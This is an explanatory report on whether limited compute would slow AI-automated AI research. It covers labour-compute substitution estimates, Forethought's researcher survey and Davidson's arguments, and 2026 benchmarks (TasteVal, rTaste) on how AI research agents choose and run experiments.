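Whether AI companies can substitute researchers for compute depends on which measure of compute matters. Based on spending by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58 if total research compute matters, which makes them good substitutes. If the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest training run matters instead, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the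 model, but the margin of error includes zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

The second version fits the idea that some advances show their value only at scale, but the data behind both versions are poor. They include estimated wages and apply OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research compute to training compute to every company in every year. That assumption nearly fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, so the second estimate is especially fragile.

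Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster, while compute keeps growing at its usual rate. Most of them named compute for experiments as the main constraint, and their guesses for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times faster than now. One expected that running experiments at smaller scales whenever possible would speed up experimental work by 5%, another by 15% to 20%, and a third by ten times. One researcher warned that some methods, such as training on human ratings, may fail in models as small as GPT-2. These answers are informed guesses at best, because Forethought found the five through its own contacts and interviewed them in March 2024, before reasoning models appeared.

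Tom Davidson argues for optimism in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of capability. Researchers might also learn to extrapolate from runs that use an ever smaller share of a company's compute. Davidson replies that the objection that only near-frontier experiments count "proves too much". Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

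The fixed-compute estimates weaken this reply. Every kind of experiment grew larger in absolute terms over that decade, and much of the measured progress came from that growth, so the decade is weak evidence about what would happen if compute stopped rising. Davidson himself gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

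Another argument for optimism is based on the effect of losing labour. If an AI company had a fifth of its present staff, nobody on the team above average, and a week instead of a year to work, but the same total compute, most people would expect it to achieve far less, perhaps a tenth as much. If losing labour hurts that badly, gaining a similar amount should help a great deal, unless the effect of labour happens to change at today's balance of labour and compute. One objection is that companies have built their methods around their current balance, so a sudden loss of labour would do more harm than a gradual one, and a sudden gain would do less good.

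A laboratory could also use its compute to perfect models a thousand times smaller than the largest it could train, because it could run many full-size tests of them. Better algorithms would then have to make up the thousandfold difference, which is about ten doublings. That would take nearly six years at the ordinary rate of one doubling every seven months, or about eleven years at the fixed-compute rate of one every 13 months. Automated researchers working ten times faster could do it in about a year. But the plan assumes that methods perfected on the smaller models will carry over to larger ones or won't need to, and a laboratory that had stayed with models the size of GPT-2 would not have seen the value of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

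Forethought adds a reason for uncertainty in both directions. If different algorithms become useful at each level of compute, the slow progress measured at fixed compute in the past is weak evidence of how much remains to be found at today's much higher levels.

### What AI research agents choose to test

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides early evidence about how AI agents spend a research budget. It gave 20 models eight research problems, with 40 hours on one H100 chip for each attempt. The model under test designed the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. At the speed assumed earlier for an H800, 40 hours comes to about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. This is close to Barnett's estimate for all the experiments in the transformer paper, so a budget of that size can support an important discovery.

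The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the compute of the best human expert on each task to reach the same score, a multiplier of 2.3 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, against $9,123 for the experts. But Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the agents' final submissions by novelty, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. Most submissions tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. The human experts' submissions had no new components either, so doing well on the tasks probably depended more on careful optimisation than on invention.

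Some results suggest that thinking can replace part of the compute. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, used compute more efficiently when it had more time to reason. When the researchers made it keep thinking between experiments, it was 1.38 times as efficient as in its strongest ordinary setting, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement. It also began writing down its predictions and what would make it stop an experiment.

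Agents did worse when the signal was unclear, which is when researchers most need judgement about expensive ideas. On four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it would have trouble telling a real 1.1x gain from luck.

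In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), the agents chose the problems themselves, whereas in TasteVal the researchers chose them. Six leading models each read seven recent papers on language models, and together they proposed 415 small experiments that might justify a larger study. AI reviewers judged that 66% of the experiments built on the source paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. About 44% matched lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written separately.

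The agents also tended to rank safe experiments first. The experiment they ranked as most worth pursuing met its own preset threshold in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for the one they ranked last. Their top choice was often the first idea they had written down, and first ideas were the most likely to be obvious. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a way reviewers found non-obvious, and their experiments met the preset thresholds about half as often as the two Anthropic models' experiments did.

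Kanke's study cannot show whether agents prefer cheap ideas to expensive ones, because it asked for inexpensive experiments and limited each to 45 minutes on one chip. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so their rankings had no consequences. AI models made all the judgements, with no human group for comparison. Kanke proposes giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own ideas, which would be a more direct test.

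For now, people still make the large decisions. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment by METR, which evaluates AI systems. It found no evidence that four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or allocate budgets. If that changes, the similarity of the agents' choices could matter as much as their caution. On one of Kanke's seven papers, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, both alone and in teams. Laboratories whose agents favour the same ideas would probably neglect the same ideas too, so none could count on a rival to revive them.
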